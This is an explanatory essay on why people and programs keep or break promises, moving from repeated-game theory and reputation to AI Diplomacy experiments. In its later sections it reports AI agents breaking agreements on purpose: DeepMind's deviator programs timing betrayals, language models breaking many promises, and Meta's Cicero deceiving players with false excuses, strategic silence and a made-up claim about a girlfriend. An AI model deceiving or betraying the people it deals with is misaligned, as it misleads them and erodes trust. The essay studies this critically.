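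The payoffs used above show roughly when this happens. If *δ* is 0.9, all later rounds together count as much as nine rounds now. A breach that ends cooperation loses the player 2 points in each of those nine, or 18 in total, and normally gains only 2. But if one round has ten times the usual stakes, defecting in it gains 20, so a selfish player who has kept every promise so far will break this one. If *δ* is 0.75, the player will do so when the stakes are just over three times the usual level. This is the kind of schemer whom participants in *Promises and lies* may have suspected.

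Most reputation models concern agents known for always taking the same action, such as a shop that always sells good products. An agent known for keeping its word has more freedom, because it can promise different things on different days. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, give the example of a firm that earns 1 from each sale of a high-quality product when its costs are low, and loses 1 when they are high. Costs are equally likely to be low or high, so a firm that always delivered high quality would average 0. An honest firm can tell its customers when to expect low quality, sell nothing on those days, and average 0.5.

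The model also allows for promises that turn out to be impossible to keep. In 1992 the manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses abroad unexpectedly wiped out the surplus. In the model, customers see only whether the firm has kept its word in the past, so they cannot tell an honest failure from a betrayal. Even so, in every equilibrium a patient firm can get nearly the full benefit of being believed, as long as it usually knows what it will be able to deliver when it makes the announcement. This is true even of an opportunistic firm, which keeps its word only because doing so is profitable.

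Oddly, the proof requires every action to have some chance of being impossible. If every action is always available to the firm, there are equilibria in which customers never trust it and it earns nothing. Bad reputations can persist in other models too. Levine (2021) studies reputation traps, in which players with a good reputation stay honest and keep it, while those with a bad one have too little to gain from honesty to repair it.

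### Mistakes, forgiveness and excuses

Grim works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose each player's choice has a 1/8 chance of being reversed. Two players who both mean to cooperate will both do so in only 49 rounds out of 64, so on average the first accidental defection comes a little over four rounds into the game. Under Grim, the players then punish each other forever, though neither meant to defect. Tit-for-tat does somewhat better, but if A defects by accident, B defects in the next round, A defects in the round after that, and they keep alternating until another mistake interrupts them.

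One remedy is to forgive some defections but not all, because a player who excuses every defection as an accident gives the partner no reason to cooperate. Some punishment therefore has to follow bad results, even when both players know that nobody cheated. A common compromise is to wait for a second defection before punishing, or to return to cooperation after a short punishment. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that people use such strategies more when there is noise. The more elaborate ones that start by cooperating accounted for about 15 percent of play on average when people could see each other's choices and 51 percent when there was noise.

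The type of noise also affects how easy it is to forgive. If bad luck hits both partners at once, a difference in their results is a clue that they behaved differently. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) based an experiment on this idea, in which two players receive identical signals whenever they choose the same action.

Partners who can talk may forgive more than they should. Under Grim, both players get 1 point a round after a breach, but they could agree to forgive it and return to 3. An offender who expects to be forgiven gets 5 and then 3 in every later round, and so loses nothing by the breach. One solution is to make the offender compensate the victim. If the offender must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, the offender gains 2 from the breach and then loses 3, which deters the breach when *δ* is at least 2/3. The victim has no reason to call off the punishment because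 it gets 5 in that round.

It isn't clear how much renegotiation matters in practice. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, theory implied that partners who could renegotiate would settle for medium effort, because they would not carry out the punishments needed to sustain high effort. Few did, but among those who cooperated, forgiving strategies were more common where the theory called for short punishments.

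Talk could also help by letting players explain their mistakes. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) tested this on 312 people in Nottingham. The game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, and each choice had a 1/8 chance of being reversed. Cooperating gave the partner either 1.5 or 2 times what it cost. In half of the sessions, players had to send a message with every choice, saying which action they had chosen. The partner saw the message alongside the resulting action, so a player whose cooperation had been reversed could say so, but a deliberate defector could claim the same thing.

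| | Partner gets 1.5 times the cost | Partner gets 2 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to cooperate in round 1, no messages | 39% | 47% |
| Tried to cooperate in round 1, with messages | 28% | 60% |
| Messages that were false | 32% | 22% |
| Players who sent at least one false message | 98% | 92% |

Messages helped when cooperation paid well enough for Grim to be an equilibrium despite the noise. When it didn't, they seem to have done harm, although that could be chance. Nearly all the lies came from players who had defected but said they had cooperated. In both versions, players lied this way about roughly 40 percent of their deliberate defections, so messages were more honest when cooperation paid more because players defected less.

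When players appeared to defect and sent the message "I meant to cooperate," it was usually false. It was true 24 percent of the time in the higher-return version and 8 percent in the lower-return version. Players still gave the excuse some credit. In the higher-return version, 52 percent forgave a partner who used it after cooperating in the previous round, compared with 29 percent if that partner admitted to defecting. Only 16 percent forgave a partner who had used the excuse in both of the last two rounds.

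In the lower-return version, where cooperation was unprofitable, the most successful players always defected and always claimed to have cooperated. They earned an average of 0.39 units a round, while those who defected openly earned 0.26. In the higher-return version, cooperative players averaged 0.91, but the few who always defected and lied about it averaged 0.99. Arechar and colleagues conclude that honest cooperation maximized earnings in that version. That seems too generous, since liars did about as well, and the clear losers were the honest defectors, who averaged 0.80. The prospect of future rounds made cooperation worthwhile for many people but did much less to make lying unprofitable.

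### When partners change

Someone who never meets the same partner twice can still have a reputation to protect if others learn how they behaved. Under indirect reciprocity, people cooperate with those who have treated others well and refuse to cooperate with those who haven't. Wolitzky (2022) emphasizes in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that how far such cooperation can extend depends on who interacts with whom, what they know about each other, and which rewards and punishments are available.

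A simple calculation shows how much gossip is needed. Suppose a player meets a new partner every round, and each later partner has a probability *r* of having heard about an earlier breach. A partner who has heard defects, and so does the player, for 1 point each. A partner who hasn't heard cooperates, so a habitual cheat gets 5. Cheating then earns an average of 5 − 4*r* in each later round, compared with 3 for honesty, and honesty pays when

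*r* × *δ* ≥ 0.5

If gossip reaches every later partner, the condition is the same as for two fixed partners. It must reach at least 56 percent of later partners when *δ* is 0.9, and 83 percent when *δ* is 0.6. If it reaches less than half of them, no amount of patience is enough to keep agents honest.

False accusations make honesty less worthwhile, because honest players get punished too. When *δ* is 0.9 and each later partner has a 10 percent chance of having heard a false report about an honest player, true reports must reach 61 percent of partners instead of 56 to keep honesty worthwhile. Missing reports also weaken the incentive to be honest. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention that the founder of the auction site eBay had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trader deserved it, apparently because users feared getting negative feedback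 in return. After a mix-up, one buyer received a check for more than the price of the item and a request not to post a negative comment.

Bad behavior can also be hard to identify. A player who defects against a known cheat may be enforcing the rules, but anyone who hears only about the defection will think the player is a cheat. Friedman and Resnick's model avoids this problem by letting everyone see the complete history, including what each player's opponents had done before, but gossip rarely includes that much detail.

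### Discarding a bad name

A bad reputation is no punishment for someone who can get a new name. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who joined an online support group for eating disorders and made up stories to win sympathy. After the group found her out, she reappeared in others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. When last heard of, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

In their model, members of a large community meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and newcomers replace the members who leave each round. If names are permanent, the community can sustain cooperation by having everyone defect for one round against anyone who has just broken the rules. If members can change names at will, a cheat can take a new name and look like a newcomer. The members could threaten to stop cooperating after any defection, but then one accidental defection or one malicious player would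 end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier rule requires newcomers to cooperate until they have a record of their own, even though established members sometimes defect against them. An agent that cheats and starts again under a new name then loses more than it gained by cheating. Online traders of cards for the game *Magic* followed a similar rule. The trader without an established reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would reciprocate.

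Honest newcomers face the same dues as returning cheats, since nobody can tell them apart. If members stay for ten rounds on average, the community loses about 5 percent of what full cooperation would produce. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the community is large and members occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does substantially better. Some distrust of strangers is therefore unavoidable when people can change their names freely.

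Changing the rules about names can reduce that loss. An entry fee discourages people from coming back under new names, but a fee high enough to deter rich people may exclude poor ones. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have a trusted intermediary issue each person only one special identifier per community. Encryption can prevent the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never sees. People could still join under an ordinary name, but others would have good reason to distrust anyone who did.

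## What happened when Diplomacy-playing programs were allowed to break agreements?

In most of the games discussed so far, players choose between two actions, and a theorist can work out on paper when keeping a promise benefits a player. Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, has far too many possible moves for that. A player has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of orders each turn, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves in chess. In December 2022, Kramár and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind published an experiment that used Diplomacy to test whether players would still benefit from breaking agreements, and whether punishment would still deter them. They built programs that could make deals with each other, let some of them break the deals, and counted how often each kind won.

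Programs that broke their agreements did very well against programs that tolerated it, but badly when most of the other programs punished them. A program tuned to break agreements only at the best moment kept nearly all its agreements.

### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, each of which supports one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. Every turn, the players negotiate, in private if they like, and then secretly write an order for each of their units. They reveal all the orders at once.

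Diplomacy has no dice and every unit has the same strength, so a unit needs help to overcome another. In an example from Bachrach and Kramár's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (2022), a Red unit in Burgundy and a Blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither gets in. If a second Red unit, in Picardy, spends its turn supporting the first, Red takes Paris.

A supporting unit can also belong to another player, which is why agreements are valuable. Suppose the unit in Picardy is Green's, and Green has promised to support Red. If Green orders it to do something else, Red's attack fails. The rules don't enforce promises, so the negotiation is cheap talk. But everyone sees the orders afterwards, so Red knows at once that Green broke the promise. In the trust game, a die roll could conceal a broken promise.

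At most one player can win a game of Diplomacy, so a deal that improves two players' chances of winning lowers the chances of some of the other five. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both players can gain without anyone else losing.

### Contracts between programs

DeepMind already had programs that played a version of Diplomacy in which players can't communicate. The programs had first learned to imitate human players, then improved through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices according to their results. Each program uses two neural networks. The policy network gives the probability of each possible set of orders in a given position, and the value network estimates each player's chance of winning from there. To choose its orders, a program samples some candidates from the policy network, simulates how the other players might move, and picks the candidate with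 the highest average chance of winning.

Kramár and colleagues gave these programs a way to make contracts. A contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair (*Rᵢ*, *Rⱼ*), where *Rᵢ* and *Rⱼ* are the sets of actions the contract allows *i* and *j* to take next turn. An action is a set of orders for all of a player's units. In one example, Red must not move from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony. Both can order their other units as they like.

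The programs negotiated under one of two sets of rules. In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract two players can make is a promise of peace for the next turn. It forbids each player to move into a province the other occupies, to enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or to help anyone else do so. Peace takes effect if both players propose it, and a player can be at peace with several others at once. A program decides whether to propose peace by simulating the next turn with and without the contract and comparing its chances of winning.

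In the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every order both players will give next turn, so *Rᵢ* and *Rⱼ* each contain a single action. Each program can offer one contract to each of the others. It then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and two programs normally have a deal only if they choose the same one. A program that offers a lopsided contract is likely to lose its partner to another program.

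### Choosing a deal both sides will accept

To find contracts that a partner would accept, the Propose-Choose programs used the Nash bargaining solution, named after the same mathematician as the Nash equilibrium. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the two players' payoffs under a deal, and *d*₁⁰ and *d*₂⁰ their payoffs if they don't make one. Among deals that leave neither player worse off, the solution picks the one with the largest value of

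(*d*₁ − *d*₁⁰) × (*d*₂ − *d*₂⁰)

In Diplomacy, the payoffs are chances of winning. In this invented example, Red and Green each have a 14 percent chance without a deal, and they could agree on any of four contracts. The last column shows what happens if Green could get 17 percent by dealing with another player.

| Contract | Red's chance | Green's chance | Product if Green's fallback is 14% | Product if Green's fallback is 17% |
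|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 24% | 15% | 10 × 1 = 10 | Green refuses |
| X | 19% | 18% | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Y | 17% | 17% | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Z | 16% | 20% | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

If Red and Green have equal fallbacks, the solution is X. Contract W has a larger total gain, but nearly all of it goes to Red. Y splits the gain equally but leaves both worse off than X does. If Green has a better alternative, the solution is Z, which gives Green more.

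Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never picks a deal if another would be better for both players, and it treats them alike when their situations are alike. Changing the units of a player's payoffs doesn't change which deal it picks, and neither does removing a deal it would not have picked.

There are too many possible contracts to check them all, so the programs sampled some actions for each side, kept those that looked best for the pair, and scored the combinations. They also had to estimate the fallbacks, which depend on the deals other players might make. To do this, a program simulated bargaining among all seven players, raised each player's fallback to reflect the best deal it could expect elsewhere, and repeated.

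### When contracts were binding

Kramár and colleagues began with programs called Baseline Negotiators, which could not break their contracts. They mixed one to six of these with silent programs and compared how often each kind won over 10,000 games. Under Propose-Choose, where negotiators agreed on an exact joint plan, they won up to 2.49 times as often as silent programs. Promising peace under Mutual Proposal helped less, and negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often.

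The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since a lone negotiator has nobody to make deals with. If every game has a winner, a ratio of 2.49 with six negotiators and one silent program means that each negotiator wins about 15.6 percent of games and the silent program about 6.3 percent. Seven equal players would win 14.3 percent each, so making deals helped each negotiator only a little, but the silent program won less than half as often as it would have among equals.

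### When programs could break their contracts

Earlier negotiating programs often could not break their agreements. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes a Diplomacy program that could not break a deal because the software it ran on did not allow it. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also studied agents that form teams through binding agreements. Diplomacy's rules allow players to break any agreement, and Kramár and colleagues next built two kinds of program that could do so.

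The Simple Deviator negotiates exactly as a Baseline Negotiator does, then chooses its orders as if it had never made a deal. It breaks a contract whenever the orders it would have chosen anyway happen to violate it. The Conditional Deviator is more calculating:

1. It assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and simulates the next turn on that basis.
2. It finds the best action among candidates drawn without regard to the contract, and the best action among those the contract permits.
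3. If the first has a higher estimated chance of winning, even by a little, it breaks the contract. Otherwise it keeps it.

Both kinds of deviator beat the Baseline Negotiators under both protocols, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. A deviator learns something from a contract about what its partner will do next turn. Under Propose-Choose, it learns the partner's exact orders and can choose the best reply to them.

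But the Baseline Negotiators were unusually easy to exploit because they did not respond to broken contracts, so a deviator could cheat the same partner turn after turn. People, like the participants in *Promises and lies*, are less tolerant of broken promises. Since the deviators built their lead against partners who never learned, it is probably close to the most a program could gain by cheating anyone.

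It is also doubtful that these programs deceived anyone about their intentions. Kramár and colleagues describe the risk as agents that "misrepresent intentions", but a Conditional Deviator works out its next orders only after it accepts a contract. It is more like the carpenter who took a better offer on Wednesday than the one who already had another booking, except that the program will look for a better offer every time. In either case the partner is wrong about what it will do, so the damage to cooperation may be much the same.

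### Refusing to deal and hitting back

Kramár and colleagues then built two kinds of program that keep their own contracts but respond when a partner breaks one. The Binary Negotiator stops making deals with that partner. The Sanctioning Agent tries to make the partner lose. Both responses last until the end of the game, as in the Grim strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

A normal program chooses the action that gives it the highest chance of winning. Let *Vᵢ* be that chance, and *Vⱼ* the chance of the deviator, *j*. After a breach, the Sanctioning Agent chooses the action with the highest value of

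*Vᵢ* − *αVⱼ*

The number *α* sets how much weight the agent gives to hurting the deviator. At *α* = 0 it doesn't punish, and as *α* becomes very large it gives almost no weight to its own chances of winning. The experiments used *α* = 1.

Suppose one action would give the Sanctioning Agent a 20 percent chance of winning and the deviator 30 percent, and another would give them 18 and 22 percent. A Baseline Negotiator would choose the first. The Sanctioning Agent subtracts the deviator's chance from its own, which gives scores of −10 and −4, so it chooses the second. Punishing lowers its own chance by 2 percentage points and the deviator's by 8. Since somebody has to win, the other five players' combined chance rises by 10 points without their doing anything.

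| Program | Does it keep its contracts? | What it does if a partner breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Always | Nothing |
| Simple Deviator | Only by coincidence | Nothing |
| Conditional Deviator | Unless breaking them looks better | Nothing |
| Binary Negotiator | Always | Refuses further deals with that partner |
| Sanctioning Agent | Always | Tries to lower that partner's chance of winning |

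Kramár and colleagues tested the defenses by putting one to six Conditional Deviators in games with Binary Negotiators or Sanctioning Agents. The Binary Negotiators' refusal to deal greatly reduced the deviators' lead and in some line-ups reversed it, but deviators could still win more often than Binary Negotiators when there were only a few of the latter. Sanctions worked better. When at least four of the seven players were Sanctioning Agents, and so outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent.

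Both defenses weakened as the number of deviators grew, partly because each program reacts only to breaches of its own contracts. The programs don't share information about breaches, so a deviator can break an agreement with one partner and still make deals with the rest. A lone deviator's breaches can eventually turn all six opponents against it, but when there are five deviators, each faces only two opponents that respond to breaches.

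Sanctions also do more harm to the agent imposing them. A Sanctioning Agent that four players have cheated compares actions by subtracting all four of their chances of winning from its own, so its own chance has relatively little influence on the decision. And if it weakens one deviator, some of the benefit goes to the others. Refusing to deal with a known deviator sacrifices less, because a contract with that player was worth little anyway, but the deviator can still win by ordinary play.

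When nobody breaks a contract, both defensive programs play exactly like Baseline Negotiators, so their readiness to punish cheating doesn't reduce the benefit they get from making deals with each other.

### A program that waits for the right moment

The Conditional Deviator is a poor test of sanctions because it breaks a contract for the slightest gain, which turns other players against it early. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator, which behaves like a Baseline Negotiator until a good opportunity comes and like a Conditional Deviator from then on. Since a Sanctioning Agent never forgives a broken contract, the Learned Deviator can surprise each partner only once, and its main decision is when to do so.

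The program looks at two quantities on each turn. The first, *φ*, is the immediate gain from deviating. It is the estimated chance of winning after the best action overall, minus the chance after the best action that keeps the contract. The second, *ψ*, measures how much harm the deviator could suffer by turning a partner against itself. Let *Qᵢ* be the deviator's own estimated chance of winning after it breaks the contract, and *Qⱼ* that of its strongest contract partner. Then

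*ψ* = the smaller of *Qⱼ* and 1 − *Qᵢ* − *Qⱼ*

The second expression is the combined chance of everyone else. The following numbers, again invented, show why the formula includes both.

| Deviator's chance | Strongest partner's chance | Everyone else's chance | *ψ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 55% | 5% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 55% | 5% | 5% |

Breaking an agreement is most dangerous in the middle row, where the partner is strong enough to hurt the deviator and still has other rivals to worry about. In the top row, the partner is too weak to do much damage. In the bottom row, the partner is strong, but the game has become a contest between the two of them, so the partner would be trying to stop the deviator anyway.

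The Learned Deviator breaks its contracts on the first turn in which *φ* is above one threshold and *ψ* is below another. These two thresholds are the only learned part of the program. Kramár and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, playing one deviator against six Sanctioning Agents in more than 40,000 games for each pair, and kept the pair with which the deviator won most often. The table shows how the best versions behaved.

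| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn when it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games in which it did so | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Against Baseline Negotiators, a program that cheated constantly could win two or three times as often as they did. Against Sanctioning Agents, the Learned Deviator did best by keeping almost every contract, and it won only very slightly more often than they did. If every game has a winner, its lead of 1.7 percent means it won about 14.5 percent of games, compared with 14.25 percent for each Sanctioning Agent.

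Even that lead may be due to chance. With 40,000 games, luck alone would typically move the ratio of win rates by about 1.4 percent, and choosing the best of many threshold pairs tends to favor a lucky one. If the reported leads come from roughly that many games, the Learned Deviator may have done no better than a program that always kept its agreements.

The 53 percent win rate after a breach doesn't show that the breach caused the wins. The program breaks contracts only when the gain is large and its partners are either weak or already its main rivals. It was probably already in a strong position in many of those games, and might have won a good share of them without breaking a contract.

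The Learned Deviator's timing resembles that of people who sacrifice a good reputation when the stakes are high enough. Some human Diplomacy players also keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that the program and these players both do so because the game's design rewards it. A grudge matters less when little of the game is left. But the Learned Deviator broke its contracts with almost a fifth of the game still to go, early enough to use the advantage it gained.

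The share of contracts the program kept makes it look more trustworthy than it is. Kramár and colleagues describe communication in these games as "almost entirely truthful", which is accurate as a count, but the few contracts the program broke were ones where it gained a lot by breaking them. A partner also can't learn much from its record, because it keeps every contract until it turns on the partner. Sanctions made it wait for a better opportunity to break a contract, which never came in most games.

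### Would the sanctions last?

The researchers programmed the Sanctioning Agents to punish deviators. Agents free to choose might stop punishing, because it lowers their own chance of winning. Unlike a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Sanctioning Agent gives up good moves to hurt the deviator, and the other players share the benefit. Each agent would therefore do better if another one did the punishing.

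Kramár and colleagues examined what might happen if Sanctioning Agents could stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. They conclude that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to an equilibrium but not quite at one. If the agents kept learning, some might occasionally break a contract. The others would then lose more by punishing breaches, and some of them might stop. Bachrach and Kramár say this could gradually erode cooperation.

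One suggested remedy is to have the same agents play many games against each other and remember what happened. If a late breach raises a program's chance of winning one game by 20 percentage points, but the resulting grudge lowers its chance by 4 points in each later game, five more games cancel the gain. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) gives general conditions under which repetition makes it rational for two agents to keep a contract. Its result assumes that after each game, both agents learn for certain whether the other broke the contract.

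The Diplomacy programs could also be certain when a partner had broken an agreement, because they could compare its orders with the contract and no program gave a wrong order by accident. This made sanctions unusually easy to use. The Sanctioning Agents never punished an honest mistake, which the Grim strategy can do, and never had to decide whether to believe an excuse.

The contracts were also very simple. Each covered two players and one turn, so the programs could not agree on a three-way alliance or exchange support this year for support next year. Longer agreements would give a partner more to lose, since one side often has to deliver first, and would leave more room for argument about whether someone had broken them.

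Another limitation is that the policy and value networks stayed fixed. They had learned from games without communication, so their estimates of who would win did not account for later deals or retaliation. The Conditional Deviator broke contracts so readily partly because its calculation left out the punishment that would follow. The Learned Deviator made up for this only through its two thresholds. A program that could change its whole strategy might find better ways to exploit Sanctioning Agents, and they might find ways to punish it that hurt their own chances less, so the lead of 1.0 to 1.7 percent is not necessarily an upper limit.

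Win rates also don't measure the main harm of broken promises. The seven players each win one game in seven on average whether they all keep their contracts or all break them, so the experiment can show who gains from a breach but not how much the group loses when nobody can rely on a promise. The learning agents in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) play a game where that loss is visible. They choose how much effort to put into limiting climate change, and in one version they can make non-binding agreements in pairs. When the researchers reduced one agent's effort and held the others' constant, that agent's reward rose, but the other agents' rewards and the group's welfare fell. The agreements in another version are called binding, but an agent can still fall short of them if it accepts a penalty, so in practice these agreements also rely on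 sanctions.

### Promises in ordinary language

Human players negotiate by writing messages, which can be vague, rather than by exchanging sets of permitted actions. Meta's program Cicero, also from 2022, negotiated in ordinary language after extensive training on human games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose language models play with no special training.

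Four of the models each played eight games as France to measure how reliable they were. One copy of the language model GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another compared each promise with the orders France gave immediately afterwards. Failing to do something it had promised counted as a breach, as did attacking a friend. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2. The table shows how often each model broke four types of promise.

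| | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Some of the difference between models comes from what they promised. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini-2.5-Flash's. But if Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini-2.5-Flash and broken each type as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48 percent of them.

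These rates are much higher than the Learned Deviator's 0.2 to 0.3 percent, but they measure different things. A contract between the DeepMind programs listed exactly what each could do, whereas GPT-4o had to judge what a message promised and whether the orders fulfilled it. In a check on 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o with different settings agreed 84 percent of the time, which Duffy and colleagues describe as moderate agreement after accounting for chance. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. The opponents could stop treating France as an ally after a breach, but they were not committed to punishing one.

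Duffy and colleagues think the models may understand strategic costs, since they kept promises that were easy to keep and broke those that would have limited their freedom most. At least part of this pattern could have a simpler explanation. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to give one particular order correctly. General-purpose models seldom gave support orders, and those they gave were often invalid, so many of the broken promises of support may have been failures of competence.

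Staying on good terms with opponents may also make a model less successful. OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2 were two of the strongest players, and o3 kept better relations with its opponents, even as its armies grew. The two scored about the same when the models could talk, but o3 did clearly better in silent games. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies, and that this reluctance disappeared in silent games, where it couldn't form alliances. They compared only two models and didn't test this explanation directly.

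## What happens when people and machines make promises to each other?

People seem to keep promises partly out of guilt and partly because they dislike breaking their word. Someone who makes a promise to a program may feel less of both. Whether the program keeps its own promises depends on how its designers connected its messages to its choices.

### An algorithm that usually did what it proposed

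Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, built a program called S# to play repeated games with people. They started from S++, the most successful of 25 algorithms they had tested against each other. S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but it and its human partners cooperated with each other in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. Pairs of people often failed to cooperate too.

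S# is S++ with the ability to send and respond to cheap talk. Each of its ready-made strategies has its own messages from a fixed list, so S# announces what its current strategy will do. When it next chooses a strategy, it favours those that fit its partner's latest proposal.

In the final study, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma and two other games on a computer that hid whether the partner was a person or S#. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether a person was paired with another person or with S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more reliably than either kind of pair. Even without messages, they did about as well as people who could exchange messages.

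Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to two human habits. Many people stopped cooperating after both players had started to, which almost always earned them fewer points, and a sizable share broke some of their promises. S# usually did what it proposed because its proposals came from the strategy it was about to follow. The researchers estimate that if people had kept cooperating and kept their promises as S# did, human pairs would have cooperated nearly as much as pairs of S#.

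Crandall told BYU News that about half of the people lied at some point, while S# is "programmed to not lie". The figure for people counts anyone who lied even once, so it doesn't show what share of their promises they broke.

### How Cicero's messages followed its plans

S# could only choose messages from a list, whereas Meta's Cicero negotiated in ordinary English with people playing Diplomacy. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, explain that Cicero's language model wrote its messages to fit a set of planned moves. In outline, each turn went like this:

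1. Cicero planned its moves. As France, for example, it might have planned to send a fleet to Portugal and an army to Marseilles.
2. The language model wrote several possible messages based on those moves.
3. Filters discarded some of them, including any that would have hurt Cicero's position.
4. Other players replied and Cicero planned again. The orders it submitted at the end of the turn came from its latest plan.

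Cicero's messages are tied to its plans, so a promise is honest when Cicero sends it, but Cicero isn't obliged to keep to the plan afterward. Suppose it tells England that its fleet will stay out of the English Channel, and five minutes later Germany offers to help with an attack there. If the attack now looks better, Cicero orders the fleet in and breaks its promise.

### Did Cicero lie?

Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with, and one developer, Mike Lewis, wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab" them. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts and concluded that this was untrue. They argue that Cicero planned some of its deceptions in advance, though some of their examples support that charge much better than others.

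In one game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement with the person playing it. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. In another game, Cicero played France and agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England together. Cicero broke its promise in both games, but neither case shows that it was already planning the attack when it made the agreement. A later change of plan would explain both cases equally well.

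The strongest example comes from the same game as the troop-free area. Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero was already planning the betrayal when it made the promise, so it can't simply have changed its plan later.

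The order of the messages makes an innocent explanation hard to believe. For the promise to have been honest, Cicero would have had to drop the plan with Germany, write to England, and then return to the plan. A program that keeps replanning could do that. A simpler possibility is that linking Cicero's messages to its planned moves did little to keep this promise honest, because the promise was about what Cicero would do *if* England was invaded, and a list of planned moves doesn't cover that case. Either way, England had good reason to feel deceived.

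In the last example, which doesn't involve a promise, a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This false answer shows that the link to planned moves did not keep Cicero honest about other subjects.

The two sides also define deception differently. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs to pursue some goal other than the truth, whether or not the program has intentions. By that definition, a program that regularly makes promises and then changes its plans can be deceptive even if every promise was honest when sent. If deception means only stating a plan one does not hold, the North Sea promise is the only serious candidate.

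### Silence and excuses

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, describes its behavior in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). He says Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans, but often stopped writing to players it was about to attack. The language model would write honest messages about the attack, and the filter would reject them all because sending them would be a bad move.

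A player Cicero had promised to help might hear nothing more from it before the attack. Checking whether each message was true when sent would not detect this.

On the next turn, Cicero would often apologize, saying it hadn't seen the other player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra guesses that it learned this from human players, who often say such things after a silence. People often accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero, as long as it didn't repeat the excuse to the same person, much like the players in Arechar and colleagues' noisy games.

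A program can also mislead people without words. Meta's Diplodocus plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. Zijlstra recalls a game in which it entered his territory, then repeatedly used its units to support his, although this had no tactical purpose. When he took this as an offer of friendship and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. A record of broken promises would not include this game, because Diplodocus made no promise in words.

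These memories come from one expert, who worked on the project. But they are unflattering to Cicero, and they explain how Meta could believe it had built an honest program while players felt betrayed.

### Cicero compared with human players

Transcripts chosen as examples of deception can't show how common it was. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games in which people filled 69 of the places and copies of Cicero the other 99. The people knew some of their opponents were machines. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

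The researchers also wrote software that identified the moves promised in each message and compared them with the sender's final orders. To measure persuasion, they recorded each player's planned moves before the negotiation. They counted an attempt to persuade as successful if the other player made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
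|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that the receiver thought were lies | 14.4% | not recorded | 7.1% |
| Messages that the sender marked as lies | not recorded | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Messages with a detected broken promise | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Attempts to persuade that succeeded | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

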